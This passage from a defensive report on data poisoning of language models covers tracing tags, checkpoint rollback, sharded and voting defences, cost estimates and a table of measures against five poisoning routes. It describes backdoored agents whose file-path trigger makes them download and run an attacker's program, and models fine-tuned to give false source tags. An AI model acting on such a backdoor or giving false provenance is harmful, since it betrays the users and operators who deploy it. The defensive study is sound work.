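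The classifier's success suggests that many of the answers were easy to recognise by subject or style, so the 96% doesn't prove that the model can identify where it learned something. Mo and colleagues point out that their method still worked when they reduced the answers to single letters, while the alternatives failed. But the comparison was uneven, because their model had access to the question and the alternatives had only the letter.

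The tagged Llama model scored 52.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 58.6% for the original. The tagged Qwen model scored 68.7%, compared with 70.1%. The comparison doesn't include models given the same training without tags, so some of this loss may come from ordinary fine-tuning. Producing a tag also increased the Llama model's response time from 0.95 to 1.46 seconds.

Mo and colleagues didn't test the method on poison, and a developer can't add it to a finished model. The tags also have to be narrow to be useful, since a single tag for Common Crawl would cover 76% of Olmo 3's training mixture. The method worked with 199 separate tags for the fictional authors, but the researchers consider it an open question whether it could handle millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags.

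### Going back to a checkpoint

Once the developer knows which documents to remove, the simplest way to shorten retraining is to restart from a checkpoint saved before the model trained on any of them. This saves little time when many poisoned documents are scattered randomly through the data. If there are m of them, the first appears, on average, 1/(m + 1) of the way through. For 250 documents, that is 1/251, or 0.4%. The larger Olmo 3 base model took 47 days to train, so restarting would save, on average, about four and a half hours.

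A checkpoint is much more useful if the poison entered late in training. If it was in the post-training data, the developer can return to the base model and repeat only the post-training, which took about nine of Olmo 3's 56 training days.

Developers could make this more likely by training on the riskiest sources last. However, many now save their best text for the end of pretraining, so they would have to give up some of the benefit of doing that or train on the risky text just before the best text.

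A developer who only wants to stop the attack might also accept a checkpoint that has seen some of the poison. If 250 poisoned documents are spread evenly through training, a checkpoint from 40% of the way through has seen about 100, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with that many. Restarting there would avoid repeating the first 40% of the run. This would no longer be exact retraining, and for most backdoors the developer wouldn't know how many poisoned documents are safe.

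Developers can also use checkpoints for tracing. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to estimate the influence of training data from checkpoints that a developer saved during an earlier run.

### Retraining only the affected parts

SISA, a method from Bourtoule and colleagues, divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines their outputs by vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. The method also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves a checkpoint before each. Retraining can then start from the checkpoint saved just before the affected slice.

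The tests used 20 shards of 50 slices each. With eight deletions from a set of shopping records, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. With 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. With 39 deletions from ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures with 1,000 classes, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top five. Starting from a network already trained on other pictures reduced that drop to about two points.

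Dividing the data into shards saves time only while there are fewer than about three deletions per shard, or 60 for 20 shards. An attack with 250 documents far exceeds that. If the developer assigned documents to shards at random, the chance that a given shard contains none of the 250 is 0.95²⁵⁰, or about 3 in a million, so all 20 models would almost certainly need retraining. The slices wouldn't help much either, because each shard would contain about 12 poisoned documents, and the first would usually be near the beginning of the shard.

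Grouping documents by source can change this completely.

| How the developer assigns documents | Where the 250 poisoned documents are | Models to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Anywhere | 20 |
| Each website to one random shard | 250 websites | 20 |
| Each website to one random shard | 5 websites | 4 or 5 on average |
| All pages with comment sections to one shard | Comments | 1 |

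The last row is realistic in one respect, since Graf and colleagues found comment sections on only 3.4% of pages, few enough to fit in one of the 20 shards. With all the poison in one shard, the developer would retrain on about 5% of the data. The other 19 models would have been trained without the poison and could outvote the poisoned one even before anyone discovered the attack.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested a similar idea by grouping users who were likely to request deletion. On simple tasks, this caused little or no additional loss of accuracy. Grouping by source could reduce accuracy more, because a model trained only on pages with comments may be weak on other subjects, and the other 19 would be trained without those pages.

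The larger drawback of dividing the data is that each model trains on only a fraction of it. A twentieth of Olmo 3's mixture is about 300 billion tokens, or about nine tokens per weight for a model with 32 billion weights. That is less than half the ratio Souly and colleagues used. Answering a request would also mean running 20 models.

Voting is also awkward for text, because 20 models can write 20 good but different answers. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) notes that a majority vote doesn't suit tasks such as generating data. Recent work on SISA still uses image networks, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026).

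### Voting with a proven limit

Separately trained models can also provide a guarantee against poison that nobody has found. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training example to one of k parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. They train one classifier on each part and take the most common answer. Adding one poisoned example changes only one part, so it can change at most one classifier's answer.

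If the winning answer c has n_c votes and each other answer c′ has n_c′, the number of changes that the result can certainly withstand is

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

The maximum is over all the other answers, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ wins a tie with c and 0 otherwise. The half brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 classifiers label a traffic sign. Thirty output "stop", 14 output "yield" and six output other labels. The margin is 16, and each poisoned example can move at most one vote from "stop" to "yield". If "stop" wins ties, ρ = 16/2 = 8, because eight changes would produce a tie at 22 votes each. If "yield" wins ties, ρ = 15/2, rounded down to 7. Altering an example counts as two changes, one removal and one addition, because the altered version may belong to a different part.

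The bound can never exceed k/2, so tolerating more poison requires more parts, which leaves each classifier with less data. The last column of the table gives the number of changes for which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to still receive the right label.

| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
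| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are so simple that 3,000 classifiers, each trained on about 20 images, were still accurate when combined. On the harder tasks, splitting the training data into more parts made both the accuracy and the guarantee worse. The guarantee covers the worst possible poison, so a real attack might need many more examples to succeed.

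A language model would need far more data per part. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed. Splitting Olmo 3's data among 500 models would give each about 12 billion tokens, enough for only about 600 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. The developer would also have to run all 500 models for every request. The models could vote on each next word, but several words are often equally suitable, so the margins would often be small.

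Assigning whole websites to parts would strengthen the guarantee against some attackers. The proof requires only that each document's part depend on that document alone, so the part can be chosen from the document's web address. An attacker who controlled five websites could then change at most five votes, however many pages they published, but someone who left comments on 250 websites could still affect up to 250 models.

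Newer versions improve the bound but keep the basic design. They include Finite Aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), and Run-Off Election, cited in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). There may be little room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learning method. A good language model needs enormous amounts of text to train, so N/n would be small.

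The trade-off is much better when the classifiers can share some trusted data. Levine and Feizi also considered an attacker who can change labels but not images. Every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels have to be divided among the classifiers. With the CIFAR-10 labels divided into 1,000 parts, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for at least half of the test images could withstand 392 changed labels.

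For language models, the closest equivalent would be to train a separate adapter for one trusted base model on each part of the fine-tuning data. Adapters are small, so retraining a few of them would take little compute. This might suit a firm that fine-tunes a classifier on data from strangers, since the adapters could vote on each label. It would not protect against poison in the base model, which every adapter would share.

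## Comparing cost and coverage in three cases

A developer should divide spending between prevention and repair according to what it is building. The three cases compared here are a developer that pretrains a 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens of web text, one that fine-tunes an open-weight model on public instruction data, and one that deploys a downloaded model.

### The price of a second training run

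Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. Running a finished model takes only the first two. The 13-billion-weight model, which is as large as the biggest one that Souly and colleagues trained in 2025, therefore needs

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Screening the same text with a classifier of 400 million weights takes

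2 × (0.4 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²⁰ operations

or about 1% as many.

We can estimate the chip-hours by scaling up from a real run. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on about 52 billion tokens in roughly nine hours, using four servers of Nvidia H100 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 288 chip-hours. The larger model has ten times the weights and trains on five times the tokens, so it would take about 50 × 288 = 14,400 chip-hours.

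In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the training run would cost between $39,000 and $51,000. The Olmo 3 team got about 30% less work out of each chip-hour, which would raise the lower figure to about $55,000.

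Companies rarely publish the size of their largest training runs, so the table uses a projected one. Carlini and colleagues cite a projection that a model with 500 billion weights would need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing. The table estimates the cost of that run by the same method, at $2.74 per chip-hour. Today's largest commercial runs may well cost more.

| Run | Operations | Chip-hours | Second training run | Screening the text once |
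|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion weights, 260 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | 14,400 | $39,000 | $400 |
| 500 billion weights, 11 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 23 million | $64 million | $17,000 |

The computing needed for screening depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model, so it falls from 1% of the computing used for training to about 0.03% in the larger run. These figures are optimistic, because small classifiers use chips less efficiently and a filter has to read more text than it keeps. Even if screening took ten times as much computing, it would add only about 0.3% to the larger run. The two-stage filter that O'Brien and colleagues built in 2025 added less than 1% to the computing.

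### Costs other than computing

For the smaller run, staff time can easily cost more than chips. Retraining costs $39,000, which would pay for about ten weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. A filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag 260,000 clean documents, and paying reviewers $30 an hour to check them at one a minute would cost $130,000, more than three times the price of retraining.

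Losing clean data hurts the larger run more. The smaller model needs only about 4% as much text as the Olmo 3 mixture contains, so its developer can discard most of the web and still fill the training set. The larger model needs nearly twice the entire mixture. Retraining also delays the larger model more, taking about seven weeks on 20,000 chips, compared with a little over two days on 256 chips for the smaller one.

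Repairs can also damage a model's abilities, as Souly and colleagues found in 2025 when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on clean examples.

The harm that a poisoned model does before anyone notices may outweigh all of this. Let p be the chance that an attack would succeed without prevention, and r the share of that chance that a preventive measure removes. If repair costs R and the model does harm worth h per day for T days, the measure is worth buying when it costs less than

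r × p × (R + hT)

If p is 1% and r is 90%, avoiding a second training run justifies spending only about $350 on the smaller model but about $580,000 on the larger one. If the smaller model would also cause $10,000 of harm a day for 60 days, the justified spending rises to about $5,750. Avoiding harm is therefore the main reason for a developer of a small model to buy prevention, while a developer of a very large one can justify it by the cost of retraining alone.

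Both p and r are guesses here, and nobody has measured r for a filter when the trigger is unknown. The formula also assumes that someone eventually discovers the attack and finds the poison. Otherwise retraining can't fix the model, and the harm continues.

### Pretraining on web text

The developer of the 13-billion-weight model controls the data and the training run, so it can use almost every measure. It should pay first for the records that retraining depends on. Apart from checkpoints, the largest of these is a copy of the training text, which takes up about a terabyte and fits on one ordinary disk.

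Developers should next make inexpensive changes to how they handle the riskiest sources. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues considered 6.5% of Wikipedia exposed to poisoning. Souly and colleagues note that this portion would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining collection. The same share of 260 billion tokens is about 700 million, more than 1,600 times the amount of poison in the gibberish experiment. An attacker is unlikely to edit that many articles, but a developer can reduce the risk by waiting a few days and leaving out versions that editors have reverted.

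Comments are also easy to remove without losing much data. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in 2026, so dropping all those pages would remove little of this developer's data, and stripping out only the comments would remove even less. WordPress ran the comments on 85.2% of the pages that had them, so rules written for WordPress alone would cover most cases. Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, but they tested neither measure. WordPress and site owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and flagging repetitive comments.

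Automatic screening comes after these steps and works best against a known campaign. General filters also remove a lot of bad text without identifying it as such. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues searched part of the FineWeb collection for pages from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless machine-generated text. Common Crawl had captured 36 such pages in the crawls they searched, and one was in FineWeb. The sample is very small, and an attacker can make up for a low survival rate by planting more pages.

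None of these measures will keep out a dishonest article on a site the developer trusts. Developers need to take more care with languages that have little text online, because an attacker can supply a larger share of that text. Graf and colleagues warn that this puts developers of non-English models at particular risk.

If the developer later finds the poison, retraining is affordable at this size and more dependable than unlearning. Post-training may not remove the poison, since the backdoor that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 survived three clean stages. The developer could test its own post-training on a harmless backdoor, which would cost about $800 for a trial the size of Graf and colleagues', but a good result would be only a rough guide to the full model.

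### Fine-tuning on public instruction data

Computing is a minor cost for a firm that fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 100,000 examples of 500 tokens each. One pass through the data takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than two chip-hours. This costs about $5, or $50 if the firm uses its chips a tenth as efficiently. Having people read every example would take over 800 hours at 30 seconds each and cost about $25,000 at $30 an hour.

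A language model of the same size could read all the examples for a few dollars, but its judgments might be unreliable, since the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 often disagreed with human reviewers. The filter would also need to catch nearly every poisoned example, because a few dozen can install a simple backdoor.

This firm should therefore spend first on finding out who wrote its data. It can pin the version and hash of each dataset, quarantine those of unknown origin and commission its own examples for the most sensitive tasks. Hashes and quarantine don't help if a trusted publisher is dishonest.

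Repair is more practical here than in pretraining because training is cheap. Suppose the firm has combined 20 datasets and someone reports a prompt that makes the model misbehave. The firm can train 20 new models, each leaving out a different dataset, and run the prompt on all of them. At $5 per model, this costs $100. If the behaviour disappears from only one model, the dataset it was trained without is the likely cause.

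Leaving out one dataset at a time is more informative than training on each one separately, because poison can be almost inactive without the clean examples that normally accompany it (Clarke et al., 2026). The test fails if two datasets carry the same backdoor, since removing either one leaves the backdoor in the other.

The firm can also finish training on clean examples that counter likely kinds of misbehaviour, which nearly removed one backdoor in Souly and colleagues' 2025 tests. The main expense is checking that the model has kept its other abilities. But retraining from the same base model cannot remove poison already in that base model.

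### Deploying a downloaded model

A company that deploys someone else's model usually can't filter the training data, make the model unlearn particular examples or retrain it from scratch. Its best first step is to check the model's signature against the original publisher's release, which takes minutes but can't detect poisoning that happened before release. If the model is a modified version of another, the company can also compare the two sets of weights.

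The company's next purchase is a test of the model on the company's own work. If a model with 8 billion weights performs 5,000 realistic tasks that use 20,000 tokens each, and runs at a tenth of the efficiency of training, the computing costs about $30. Preparing the tasks and a safe copy of the company's systems will cost far more. Microsoft's scanner is a useful addition for models whose files are available, though Bullwinkel and colleagues' 2026 tests did not include poison from the web.

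Routine repair is harder to justify. The defensive-backdoor method that Iwahana and colleagues published in 2026 requires the defender to guess the attacker's aim and provides no way to confirm that the repair worked. Bouger and colleagues found in 2026 that the extra training can also lower a model's benchmark scores.

If the company has good reason to distrust a model, replacing it is usually safer than repairing it. The company must pay for new tests and perhaps for changes to its software, and the replacement may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. If a model's training data is published, outsiders can at least search it for the poison after an incident. But Graf and colleagues point out that publishing the sources and filters also helps attackers plan.

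### Which measures work against which attacks

The table covers five attacks: replacing the files a dataset links to, timing Wikipedia edits so that a snapshot captures them, planting comments, poisoning fine-tuning sets before release, and altering checkpoints after release.

"Effective" means a measure worked well in tests or works by definition, as a hash check does. "Weak" means much of the poison or its effect remained in tests, and "mixed" means tests gave both kinds of result. A dash means the measure can't act on the attack. Repairs work on the finished model, so their entries include tests on similar poison that researchers inserted directly.

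| Measure | Changed web content | Edits before a snapshot | Comments on ordinary pages | Poisoned fine-tuning sets | Tampered checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking hashes or signatures | Effective | – | – | – | Effective |
| Waiting for reverts | – | Effective | – | – | – |
| Stripping out comments | – | – | Untested | – | – |
| Preferring traceable sources | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
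| General filters and deduplication | Untested | Untested | Weak | Weak | – |
| Rewriting the text | – | Untested | Mixed | Untested | – |
| Scanning for memorised poison | Untested | Untested | Untested | Effective | Effective |
| Clean training | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Unlearning known poison | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Mixed | – |
| Pruning | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Weak | Weak |
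| Defensive backdoor | Untested | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Retraining, all poison found | Effective | Effective | Effective | Effective | – |
| Retraining, some poison missed | Mixed | Untested | Untested | Untested | – |
| Limits on an agent's actions | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Some of the good results are narrow. The result for waiting comes from Carlini and colleagues' records of past Wikipedia edits and doesn't cover edits that nobody reverts. The scanner's result applies only to triggers that are fixed phrases. Rewriting is rated mixed because, in Graf and colleagues' 2026 tests, it removed most triggers but kept most false claims.

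Protection is least reliable against poisoning through comments. The only measure rated effective is retraining after finding every poisoned page, but finding them all is unlikely when the text is scattered over thousands of websites. Stripping out comments, the most direct preventive measure, requires few resources but is untested.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A developer who can trust neither the data nor the repair can still limit the damage by restricting what an agent can do, as Hu and colleagues recommend. Blocking the trigger is not always practical. Their most effective trigger was an ordinary file path, which a company could not delete from its agent's input without making the agent less useful. An automatic judge rated 98.5% of the commands this trigger produced as able to run as the attacker intended.

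The simplest limit is to give an agent only the files, passwords and network access that its task requires. The command in Hu and colleagues' experiments downloaded a program from the attacker's server and ran it. An agent that could reach only a short list of approved sites could not have downloaded it. Running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated system with nothing valuable in it, limits the harm if a bad command runs.

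The company can also check each action before it happens. It can allow a list of routine commands and require a person to approve anything else, such as making a payment or deleting files. If an agent issues 2,000 commands a day and 98% are on the list, someone has to review the other 40. If the list is much shorter, the reviewer will get more requests and may start approving them without reading them. A separate classifier can also screen commands, but it will make mistakes too.

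These limits take staff time and make the agent slower and less capable. But they also protect against honest mistakes and malicious instructions on a web page, so a company may want them even if it thinks poisoning is unlikely. Hu and colleagues did not test the limits against their backdoored agents.

Limits on a model's actions do not prevent biased answers or false medical advice. They may also miss a coding agent that writes subtle security flaws into a program, because the agent is supposed to save files. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poisoned pretraining data could plant such behaviour as durably as a fixed command. A company concerned about such flaws would have to review and test the code before using it.
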